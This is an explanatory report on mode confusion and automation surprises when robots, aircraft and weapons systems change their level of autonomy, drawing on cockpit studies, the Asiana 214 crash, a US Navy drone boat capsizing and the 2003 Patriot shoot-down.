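# Mode confusion and automation surprises when robots change their level of autonomy during a mission

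## Modes, authority and changes of control in robot teams

Mode confusion is a false belief about which state a machine is in or how it behaves in that state. Psychologists first studied the resulting errors among users of word processors and other simple devices (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*), and then among airline pilots. People who supervise robots now face the same problem because many uncrewed vehicles fly or drive themselves for part of a mission and follow a person's commands for the rest.

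Suppose one operator is looking for a missing hiker with three small drones. The first flies a route that she drew on a map before takeoff. She is flying the second herself, with a joystick, to look under some trees. The third is flying home because its software ended the search when its battery ran low. If she pushes the joystick forward, the second drone moves forward. The same push might have no effect on the first drone, and on the third it might cancel the return, depending on how the manufacturer wrote the software.

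The three drones are in different modes. A mode is a state in which a machine follows one set of rules for behaving and for interpreting commands. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes it as the machine's "manner of behavior". The paper adds that a complex machine has several subsystems, each with its own modes, so its status at any moment is a vector, a list with one entry for each subsystem. If a drone has four flight modes, three camera modes and two radio modes, it has 24 possible combinations, and three such drones together have 13,824. An operator will meet only a small fraction of these, but she cannot always know beforehand which ones. A transition is a change from one mode to another, or from one holder of control to another.

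The level of autonomy is how much of its task a vehicle carries out without the operator. Vehicles at the same level can be in different modes. A drone following a route and a drone circling a fixed point need equally little input from the operator, but they will be in quite different places in five minutes. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* makes the same point about cars, noting that a vehicle built for one level of automation can operate in several modes within that level.

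Authority is the right and ability of one agent, human or machine, to control a function against the wishes of another. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define it for a pair of agents and a particular resource, so authority over a drone has to be specified by resource and by the agents involved. The operator may have authority over the second drone's camera while its collision-avoidance software can overrule her on direction whenever a branch is near. Authority also comes in degrees. Initiative is the right to start a change in who controls what. The software that steers the first drone controls the motors, but if the operator can take them back at will and only she may start such a change, the software has neither authority over her nor initiative. The third drone's software did have the initiative, and it started a change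 of control itself.

Her work with the first and third drones is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, use the term in a strict sense, in which a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts now and then, while a computer closes the control loop, meaning that it senses the effects of its own actions and corrects them. A looser usage includes computers that turn an operator's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback to her. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Only intervening need involve manual control. She flies the second drone by hand, though, and while she looks for gaps between branches she isn't monitoring the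 other two much.

### Why autonomy changes during a mission

Many of the difficulties would go away if designers permanently fixed each vehicle's level of autonomy, which is possible. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, plant workers with brief training drove robots by remote control for hours at a time while wearing protective suits. The robots had various autonomous capabilities, but the people in charge did not trust these capabilities enough to use them, according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019).

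When vehicles depend wholly on their operator, she can steer only one at a time, and none if the radio link fails. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, give the example of a rescue robot that a person drives while the connection is good and that has to carry on by itself when the connection is poor. Tessier and Dehais use "neglect" to cover communication delays and broken links as well as times when the operator is absent or busy, and hold that autonomy is needed to make up for it.

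Full autonomy has the opposite weakness. Tessier and Dehais observe that algorithms cannot handle situations they were not designed for, and that a human must make some decisions, such as military ones. Better software weakens the first objection but not the second, which concerns who ought to decide. Chiou and colleagues mention judging whether a victim is dead or alive from incomplete information, which may be a case of both.

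So designers let the level vary, an approach called variable autonomy. In most such systems, the human and the machine take turns controlling the vehicle (traded control). In others, both act on it at once (shared control), which can make some switching unnecessary but raises other problems. There is some evidence that switching helps. Chiou and colleagues let operators change at will between driving a robot with a joypad and clicking on a destination for it to reach autonomously, and they report better navigation than with a single way of operating. It is hard to say how far such results apply to real missions. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy and found that half of the experiments took place in virtual environments and most of the rest on contrived courses, often with students as operators. But the case for transitions does not depend on these experiments,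 because a drone that loses its link will enter some mode that its operator did not choose at that moment, even if it only hovers until the battery is flat.

Every change in a robot's level of autonomy can go wrong. Methnani's survey *Who's in charge here?* (2024) warns that badly judged or badly timed changes can lead to errors, conflicts over control and frustration, and eventually to people no longer using the system. Designers can reduce the number of modes and simplify the rest, as Sarter and Woods recommend for cockpits, but keeping only one mode would mean giving up either the human operator or the robot's autonomy.

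### Who may change the level of autonomy

Three schemes govern who may change a robot's level of autonomy. Under adjustable autonomy, only the human may change it. When the operator has finished looking under the trees, the second drone returns to its route if she presses a button, but hovers if she forgets. Under adaptive autonomy, only the machine may change the level. The third drone would start for home by itself, and she could not call it back even if she had just seen the hiker on its camera. Under mixed initiative, either may start a change. The drone could turn for home and she could overrule it, or she could hand it a task and it could hand the task back.

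Researchers use these names inconsistently. Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 defined the general idea, under six different terms, and some used "adjustable" and "adaptive" interchangeably. Chiou and colleagues use "human-initiative" for what this report calls adjustable autonomy.

Tessier and Dehais describe the trade-offs of each scheme. Adaptive autonomy can react faster than a person and behaves predictably in situations its designers foresaw, but the operator cannot step in when she thinks the machine is wrong. Adjustable autonomy lets her anticipate trouble and take over, but performance suffers when she is slow or mistaken. Mixed initiative should combine the strengths of both, but it leaves open who has priority when the operator and the machine disagree.

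Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared the three schemes. Participants supervised 200 simulated searchers that had ten minutes to find five missing people, using items scattered from the missing people's backpacks as clues. In the adaptive condition, participants only sorted the objects that the searchers found. When a participant confirmed a backpack item, some searchers switched by themselves to a finer sweep around it. In the adjustable condition, the participant had to order each change in the level of autonomy. In the mixed condition, either the participant or the searchers could change the level. With 18 participants, mixed initiative gave the highest probability of success, about 57 percent, followed by adjustable and then adaptive autonomy.

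That ranking needs some care, because an earlier experiment with 12 participants found no significant difference between the schemes on the most important measures. Before the second experiment, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of detecting things, which made good human guidance more useful. Together, the two experiments support the claim that mixed initiative does well when the person and the machines are good at different things and the machines can keep working without waiting for an answer. Hardin and Goodrich draw much the same conclusion, and add that the interface must let the person deal quickly with many machines.

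A smaller finding is more directly relevant to mode confusion. In the adjustable condition, the searchers stood idle 18 percent of the time, partly because supervisors did not notice that they had finished. Only the supervisor could change the level of autonomy, but the searchers went from sweeping to waiting on their own. Giving only the human control over the level of autonomy therefore does not guarantee that the human knows what a vehicle is doing, because its behavior can change while its level of autonomy stays the same.

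In mixed-initiative control, humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative from (to) each other" during a mission, according to a definition by Jiang and Arkin that Chiou and colleagues quote. In a simulation, Chiou and colleagues found that mixed initiative improved navigation and lowered operators' workload compared with leaving every switch to the human. When they moved to a physical robot, the operator and the switching software came into conflict over control. An operator in this position has the added burden of tracking whether she or the software set the mode, as well as the mode itself, because software that has just switched a robot to autonomy may do so again as soon as she switches it back.

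### Confusion, error, surprise and malfunction

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse a false belief about the mode, a wrong action, a surprise, and a fault in the machine. An incident with an ordinary car separates them fairly well. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani, driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, which overrides the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no light to show that it was still on. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp, expecting to coast down to a low speed. Just below 40, the cruise control began to maintain the set speed again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an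 intersection, which was empty.

For ten miles Degani wrongly believed that the cruise control was off. Such a false belief about the mode is called mode confusion. It did no harm here, because holding down the pedal works equally well whether the cruise control is off or merely overridden. On the ramp he made a mode error, which means acting, or failing to act, in a way that would suit a different mode from the one the machine is in. He lifted his foot, which was right for a car under manual control, but did not disengage the cruise control, as the actual mode required. The result was an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator does not expect. The cruise control worked as designed throughout.

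A false belief about the mode usually leads to a wrong action and then a surprise, but each can occur without the others. An operator can know that one drone is following its route and still push the joystick, because she has been flying a second drone by hand for the last ten minutes. This is a mode error without a false belief. An operator can also act correctly without understanding the automation. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots abort a takeoff in a simulator, and only four managed the automation entirely correctly. One of the four explained that he had been trying to follow standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing.

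A surprise may come from something other than the mode. The operator may know that the third drone turns for home at a certain charge, and see at once on her display that it has done so, but not have expected it so soon because the cold drained the battery faster than usual. Most surprises seem to do little damage. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each experienced about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they review put the aircraft into an undesired state. These figures come from pilots' own reports, so they leave out any confusion that went undetected.

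A malfunction can occur without mode confusion or surprise. For example, a drone's motor may fail after a temperature warning, but the operator expects the failure, knows the drone's mode and lands it correctly. A malfunction may also start the whole sequence, for instance when a bad sensor reading triggers a transition.

Others define mode confusion differently. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, complained that the literature used the term with surprisingly different meanings. In their later *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, mode confusion occurs when the system's observed behavior is out of step with the user's mental model of how it behaves. Taken literally, this means that Degani was not confused until the car surged forward, since everything he had observed until then fitted what he believed. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic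 process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead to inappropriate control actions and so to losses, which leaves out the harmless cases. Someone who counts only accidents or surprises will miss the ten miles on the highway when the driver was already wrong and there was still time to correct him.

### Three ways of not knowing

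Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, means knowing which mode a machine is in, what it will do in that mode, and what would make it change modes. Pilots raise the same issues when they ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Degani and colleagues find three sources of mode problems: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict what the next transition will bring.

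A person can understand a machine completely and still mistake which mode it is in. Andre and Degani describe a viewer who tries to mute the television with a universal remote control when the phone rings during a film. Nothing happens, because the remote is still set to operate the video recorder. The viewer may know what every button does in every mode, but the remote has no display, so they can tell the current mode only by remembering which button they pressed last.

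Misunderstanding a mode is a different failure, and a clearer label would not fix it. In the same simulator study by Sarter and Woods, the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway. About half the pilots did not know how this would affect the flight computer's behavior, and they could not explain it afterwards either. A drone operator has the same problem if she correctly reads "return" on her screen but expects the drone to fly straight back at its present height, when it will climb first.

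Finally, an operator may not know who or what is in control. During the aborted takeoff, 65 percent of the pilots did not know that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Yet 15 percent of these pilots could afterwards describe the active modes and what the system had been doing. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert because the pilots had it but could not use it at the time.

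There may also be nobody in control. Tessier and Dehais list this among the unexpected changes of authority, and mention crews who are not flying the aircraft and do not realize that the autopilot has disconnected. A robot team may also have a second operator at another control station, whose joystick can steer the same drone. If each operator assumes the other is flying it, the drone may be left without a pilot even though both see "manual" on their screens and know what manual control means.

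## How airline pilots lose track of cockpit modes

For much of a flight, an airline crew watches the aircraft carry out earlier instructions, just as the drone operator watches her first drone. On the Boeing 737-300, the airliner Sarter and Woods studied, pilots give those instructions in two places and check them in a third.

Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for entering a route with its altitudes and speeds. The flight management system can then fly the whole route through the autopilot and autothrottle, using lateral navigation mode for the track over the ground and vertical navigation mode for height and speed. If an air traffic controller wants a different heading at once, the pilot may not have time to type it in. The pilot then uses the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windshield, to dial in the new heading and select the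 mode that will capture and hold it. Altitude works in much the same way. In level change mode, for example, the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude shown in the panel's window.

The mode annunciations are short codes on the display that shows each pilot the aircraft's pitch and bank. They name the active pitch, roll and thrust modes, and any modes armed to engage next.

These codes can change without anyone pressing anything. When the aircraft reaches the altitude set in the window, the system switches from a climb mode to altitude hold. If the controller then clears the crew to climb further, they must both dial in the new altitude and select a climb mode again. Other automatic changes protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the airspeed drops and the system switches to level change, which maintains a safe speed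 but abandons the rate of climb the pilot asked for.

### What pilots reported

In a survey from the late 1980s that Sarter and Woods cite, about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods put the same statement to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual cases. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said it had modes and features they did not understand. Their descriptions of actual cases are more useful than these percentages, which are a weak guide to pilots in general because few pilots replied and those with a case to describe may have been more likely to do so.

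Vertical navigation accounted for more than 60 of these cases. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but the controller stopped their climb at 29,000, and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the control display unit. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

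Another 28 reports concerned mode changes pilots had not commanded, most often a switch from vertical speed to level change. Over 50 described the computer rejecting what pilots typed, largely because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software.

The reports show why pilots ask the questions they do about automation. The crew at 29,000 feet had to work out why the automation had not started the descent. Pilots who lose track of the system's target altitude or speed do not know what it is doing, and those who cannot picture the descent the computer has calculated do not know what it will do next. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) later added other questions they had heard, including "How did I get into this mode?"

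Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews over 15 training sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine tasks, and in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system work together. They had trouble with the same things as the pilots in the survey, so these problems were not limited to a few people.

### The simulator study

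Sarter and Woods then designed a simulator study around these difficulties, using a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the 20 pilots in the study, 14 flew the 737-300 in regular airline service and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, recorded what they did and introduced failures. During quiet stretches, the pilots answered questions about what the automation would do next or in a hypothetical situation.

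Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on the following probes.

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main thrust annunciations during takeoff | 15 of 20 named one or neither |
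| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 could not |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 7 of 20 knew no way; 7 more mixed methods that work with methods that do not |
| Explain how each of two kinds of vertical navigation descent holds its speed | 11 of 20 failed on one kind, 12 on the other |
| Predict the effect of too steep a climb in vertical speed mode | 11 of 20 could not |
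| Explain the effect of losing the vertical landing beam | 46 percent failed for a loss at about 3,000 feet, 85 percent for one below 1,500 feet |

The takeoff probe depends on how the autothrottle behaves below 64 knots. It moves the thrust levers to takeoff power and pushes them forward again if a pilot pulls them back. Above that speed, it leaves them where they are. A pilot who aborts the takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff power while the aircraft is braking. When Sarter and Woods asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots realized what they had missed.

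Pilots need to know how to leave approach mode quickly, because a controller may order an aircraft that is about to land to turn away at once from other traffic, which leaves no time to try one button after another. Eight of the 20 pilots also selected the mode without first lowering the altitude in the panel's window, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend.

When the vertical beam failed, its indicator simply disappeared from the display. A vanishing symbol is evidently a poor alarm, since some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the instrument.

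The experienced line pilots did clearly better than the trainees on only three tasks. One was predicting the effect of too steep a climb, which all six trainees failed to do. The line pilots also forgot less often to activate a mode after entering new values. The study is a limited guide to real flying. In many probes, pilots only had to say what they would do, and they were told not to hurry. A real emergency would allow less time, though a second pilot might catch the mistake.

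### Weak feedback and faulty models

Sarter and Woods trace most of these failures to weak feedback and gaps in the pilot's mental model, which make each other worse. The cockpit contains all the necessary information, but the pilot has to gather it from the annunciations, the map, the panel and several pages of the control display unit, often during the busiest part of the flight. A pilot who understands how the system behaves and how its modes affect one another can make do with poor displays for a while. But poor displays also make it hard to notice gaps in that understanding, so flying more hours does not necessarily fill them. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The situations that would expose a gap are also rare, and pilots can avoid most of them by keeping to a few familiar methods.

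Later evidence supports the point about experience. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, neither flying hours nor time in automated aircraft predicted how well airline pilots explained surprising events. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described several such events to pilots, asked for possible causes, and received 178 usable questionnaires. When an aircraft turned too sharply and overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, 83 percent of the pilots who considered the case gave only acceptable explanations. When an aircraft under vertical navigation missed its altitude restrictions, 21 percent did. Overshooting the beam is easy to understand because it could happen to anyone flying by hand, whereas the descent depends on calculations that the pilot never sees.

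### Between automatic and manual

Sarter and Woods found that much of the difficulty with cockpit automation arises when pilots move between intermediate levels, where they have taken back some decisions and left the rest to the machine. Discussions of cockpit automation often focus instead on when a pilot takes over from the autopilot.

Suppose a controller asks a crew descending under vertical navigation to level off for a minute, and they do so with the mode control panel. Several pilots in the survey were unsure whether the aircraft would rejoin the planned descent when the crew selected vertical navigation again. There are now two sets of targets, one in the panel's window and one on a page of the control display unit that may not be on the screen, and the mode determines which set the aircraft follows. In the simulator, some pilots used a panel mode to start a turn or climb, typed in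 the new plan, and then never switched to the mode that would follow it.

Experienced pilots seem to know that switching to a lower level of automation can make modes and targets harder to track. Eleven of 14 line pilots gave this reason for reprogramming vertical navigation when they were told, at 29,000 feet in a simulator, to descend because of traffic. Five of the six trainees chose the level change mode instead. Near the ground, where typing would keep their eyes off the instruments for too long, the line pilots mostly preferred the mode control panel. Air traffic control asks for most such changes during climb and descent, when the crew is already busy. Researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps most at quiet times and adds work at busy ones.

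### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying had more than 9,000 hours of experience but only 43 on the 777, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), and was still training on it. The captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

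The crew agreed to a controller's request to keep up 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, but they descended too slowly and reached that point well above the normal path. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode much like level change on the 737. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* explains that the altitude window on the panel was set to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below 2,000 feet, so it began to climb. The pilot had overlooked the altitude in the window, as eight of the 20 pilots in the simulator had done when they selected approach mode.

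The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, but the autothrottle was still on. When he moved the levers, it switched to hold, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on flight operations in the case, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. With hold mode, they could move the levers without the autothrottle moving them back. None of the three pilots noticed the change to hold. The pilot flying had also not called out "flight level change" when he selected that mode, and the instructor, who was probably attending to the flaps, had missed the selection.

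The crew could still have regained automatic speed control by accident. On approaches like this one, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors (the guidance bars on the pilots' displays) and then switching one back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and held the correct 137 knots. The instructor followed the habit only loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

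At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots, but it was still falling. The thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when 700 would have kept it on the path. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at this point. They noticed they were low and slow at about 200 feet, where the speed was down to 118 knots according to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*. They tried to climb away only after descending below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

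The pilot flying told investigators that he believed the autothrottle should have come out of idle. He had therefore missed the change to hold mode and misunderstood what hold does after a pilot overrides the autothrottle in flight level change mode. A more noticeable mode display might not have helped, because he would still have had to know that "hold" meant the autothrottle was no longer controlling airspeed.

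There was some dispute about how much the design was to blame. The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and the unintended loss of automatic speed control among the probable causes. It named as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it, which made a mode error more likely. According to KQED, Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have protected it even in hold, and regulators in the United States and Europe had warned Boeing about the problem. Mode confusion explains why the pilots did not expect the speed to fall, but it does not fully explain why three of them failed to act on an airspeed indicator that reads the same in every mode. For that failure, the NTSB also pointed to workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

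### How common surprises are, and how rarely they do harm

Automation surprises rarely end in accidents like this one. The Dutch pilots whom de Boer and Hurts surveyed had about three surprises a year, mostly without serious consequences, and each pilot had one serious enough to require a report only once every one to three years. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 pilots could still expect them to have at least 300 reportable experiences a year, though fewer separate events, since two pilots share a cockpit.

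Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The link with experience need not contradict Mauro and colleagues, because a pilot can learn to avoid a surprise without being able to explain it. De Boer and Hurts conclude that surprises come fundamentally from the complexity of the system and its interface, not from pilots' errors in thinking. In a related survey, *Models of Automation surprise* (2017), the data fitted a model based on distributed cognition, the idea that the thinking in a cockpit is spread over the crew and their instruments.

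The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US body of airlines, manufacturers and regulators, examined 50 incidents in detail for *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). In almost all of them, the crew did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to make it correct the error. In all 50, the crew failed to return the aircraft to its intended path in good time, and switching to another level of automation often made matters worse. The team chose these cases from incident and accident reports, which mostly leave out surprises that pilots quickly put right. The cases therefore show what serious surprises have in common, but the Dutch survey is a better guide to how often surprises happen.

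Five years before the Asiana 214 crash, the team gave a similar example, in which a pilot makes a control input that would be right with the automation off, but the automatic thrust is still on and in an unsuitable mode.

### What carries over to uncrewed vehicles

Woods and Sarter expect surprises to be most likely when a machine acts without having just received a command, its user has an incomplete mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback. A drone that turns for home by itself easily meets all three conditions, especially if its operator has never seen it do so and the only announcement is a small word on a screen.

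Drone operators have fewer cues than pilots for noticing a mode error and recovering from it. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover their mistake from the aircraft's behavior and seldom from the displays. The pilot of Asiana 214 missed the change to hold mode, but he responded to the unwanted climb. A drone operator feels no climb and usually hears no engine, and her video and data may arrive late. With a two-second delay, a drone flying at 15 meters per second is 30 meters beyond where she sees it. If she is watching another drone, she will not see the first one's behavior until she looks back.

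The operator will probably also have had less training than an airline pilot. The line pilots in the simulator study averaged about 8,500 flying hours, roughly 1,000 of them in highly automated cockpits, and they still had gaps in their understanding. An operator who has taken only a short course will have more gaps, although her machine may have fewer modes to learn. If she is flying a small drone with rotors, it can often hover while she works out what has happened, and nobody is on board. An airliner or a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

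The Commercial Aviation Safety Team advises pilots who do not understand what the automation is doing to switch to a more direct level of control and, if necessary, fly by hand until the aircraft is back on its path. An operator with three drones can do this for one of them, but the other two will stay in their current modes, and she will have even less time to find out what those are.

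## What sets off a change of autonomy

While the operator recovers one drone, the other two may also change mode, and whether she can predict this depends on what triggers the change. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists several ways software can determine when to take over a task. It can wait for a critical event in the mission, measure the operator's performance, monitor her heart rate or other bodily signals, or use a model to predict when she will need help. Designers can also combine these methods. Hardin and Goodrich mention another common trigger, which is a robot detecting that it has stopped making progress. People also trigger changes, sometimes unintentionally.

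| What starts the change | Example | What the operator must know to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate command | She takes manual control of a drone | The drone's present mode, what the command does in that mode, and who else can send it |
| Accidental command | A slip at a control screen releases a lock | Which inputs can change the mode, and that someone has just sent one |
| Mission event | The battery runs low, or a searcher finds a clue | Which events count, at what threshold, and how close each one is |
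| Measured drop in performance | A robot makes too little progress, or its operator misses too much | What the software measures, over what period, and the current score |
| Inference about the operator's state | Her heart rate suggests overload | How the software turns signals into an estimate, and the current estimate |

An operator can predict a switch if she knows the rule and can see the quantity it depends on. If the third drone always turns for home at 30 percent charge, she only needs to check the battery gauge. If its software took over whenever its estimate of her workload passed some limit, she would need to know the current estimate just when she had the least attention to spare. But some designs that Parasuraman and colleagues describe also use a model of the operator, and their switches are easier to predict. Automation comes on at a fixed point in the mission because the model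 predicts that operators in general will be struggling by then, so anyone who knows the schedule can predict the switch.

### Deliberate and accidental commands

A change of autonomy is easy to predict when it follows a deliberate command, at least for the person who gives it. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes a pilot giving such a command in a hurry. A Peregrine, an uncrewed helicopter, suddenly lost height while landing. Lieutenant Commander Hill took manual control by pressing three buttons in the right order, commanded a full climb, and then landed the aircraft by hand. Someone is unlikely to enter that sequence by accident, but entering it takes time, which is short when an aircraft is falling.

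On June 23, 2025, an unintended command led to a boat capsizing in California. The US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats, called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), with autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*; Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reprints the passage. The GARCs had their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off while support boats towed them out of Channel Islands Harbor. As a precaution, the autonomy software was to stay off until the GARCs were well out to sea.

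An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of the drone boats a message that disabled the safety lock on its autonomy mode. The boat, which was running the L3Harris software, entered that mode and lurched forward while still tied to the towboat. In autonomy mode it had to keep 80 meters away from every other object, which was hard to do under tow. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, swung from side to side across the towboat's bow, and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the drone, fell into the water. The drone then turned back and drove toward the overturned boat, and nobody has explained why. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third towboat picked up the man in the water, who was not seriously injured. The whole incident took about three minutes.

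The Navy's account appeared a week after the accident in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy put the accident at about 3:28 p.m. and attributed it to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not mention a lock or an autonomy mode. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. In August, The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* attributed the command to a human participant, as Manson does.

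The two accounts are consistent if the engine engaged because the boat had entered autonomy mode. They still don't explain what ordered the change of mode, since disabling a lock only permits one. Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". The software may have already requested autonomy, with only the lock preventing it, or a second signal may have followed. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters, in a report published by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), that human error had combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's systems and the outside autonomy software. A slip of the finger is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

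Afterwards, the drone boats got a physical button to block accidental commands like the one sent from the dock, and a prominent display of their current mode. The display would help someone in the towboat captain's position, who could otherwise tell the mode only from how the drone boat moved, but it would not let him stop the boat. The Pentagon also paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris after a second accident in July, in which one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. L3Harris told Manson that the operator on the dock was not its employee. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that a year later the Navy was using the same type of boat in exercises with live weapons.

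### The 2003 Patriot shoot-down

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing allows it to fire.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew of two. Commanders then wanted a second look at targets, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened next. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, which the Army asked to examine the human factors behind the shoot-downs.

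On April 2, interference between radar signals produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

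In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the order would now lead to an automatic launch or did not remember it under pressure. If he did not know, this was mode confusion. If he knew but did not think of it, his knowledge was inert, like that of the pilots who forgot the autothrottle during an aborted takeoff. Keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution had made the mistake possible, because a routine order to ready them became the last step before firing.

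The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays a different version from US Central Command. According to its summary, operators at two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The center then ordered two missiles launched. Taken literally, this version involves no mode error, only a wrong identification. Investigators may have called the order a launch order because it led to a launch, which would bring the two versions closer. Hawley's version is more specific and explains how a launch could follow from an order that the director did not intend as a launch order. The summary does not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile.

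After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorization. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and included similar incidents in its training. Hawley reports that such incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

On the dock and, if Hawley is right, at the command post, a person released a lock and the automation then acted without further input. Someone who releases a lock needs to know what the automation will do next. The drone operator could make the same mistake if she cleared a "hold" on a drone after a colleague had loaded a new route, expecting the drone to stay where it was until she pressed "start".

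### Triggers in a simulated search

Designers may also give a command a second effect on purpose. In Hardin and Goodrich's simulated search with 200 searchers, participants confirmed an item from a missing person's backpack by clicking "keep". The click did not redirect any searchers under adjustable autonomy, but under adaptive autonomy and mixed initiative it also set off the finer sweep, with searchers 6 meters apart instead of 30. They kept searching there until the participant confirmed that they had found the person.

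Adjustable autonomy also had a hidden rule, which made the searchers' behavior depend on the size of their search area. Participants could draw this area around a confirmed item and assign searchers to it. If the area was smaller than 22,500 map cells (the size of a 150-by-150 square), the searchers repeated their search until they found the person. If it was larger, they swept it once and then waited for instructions. Participants gave the order in both cases, but to predict its effect they had to know the limit and judge the size of the area they had drawn.

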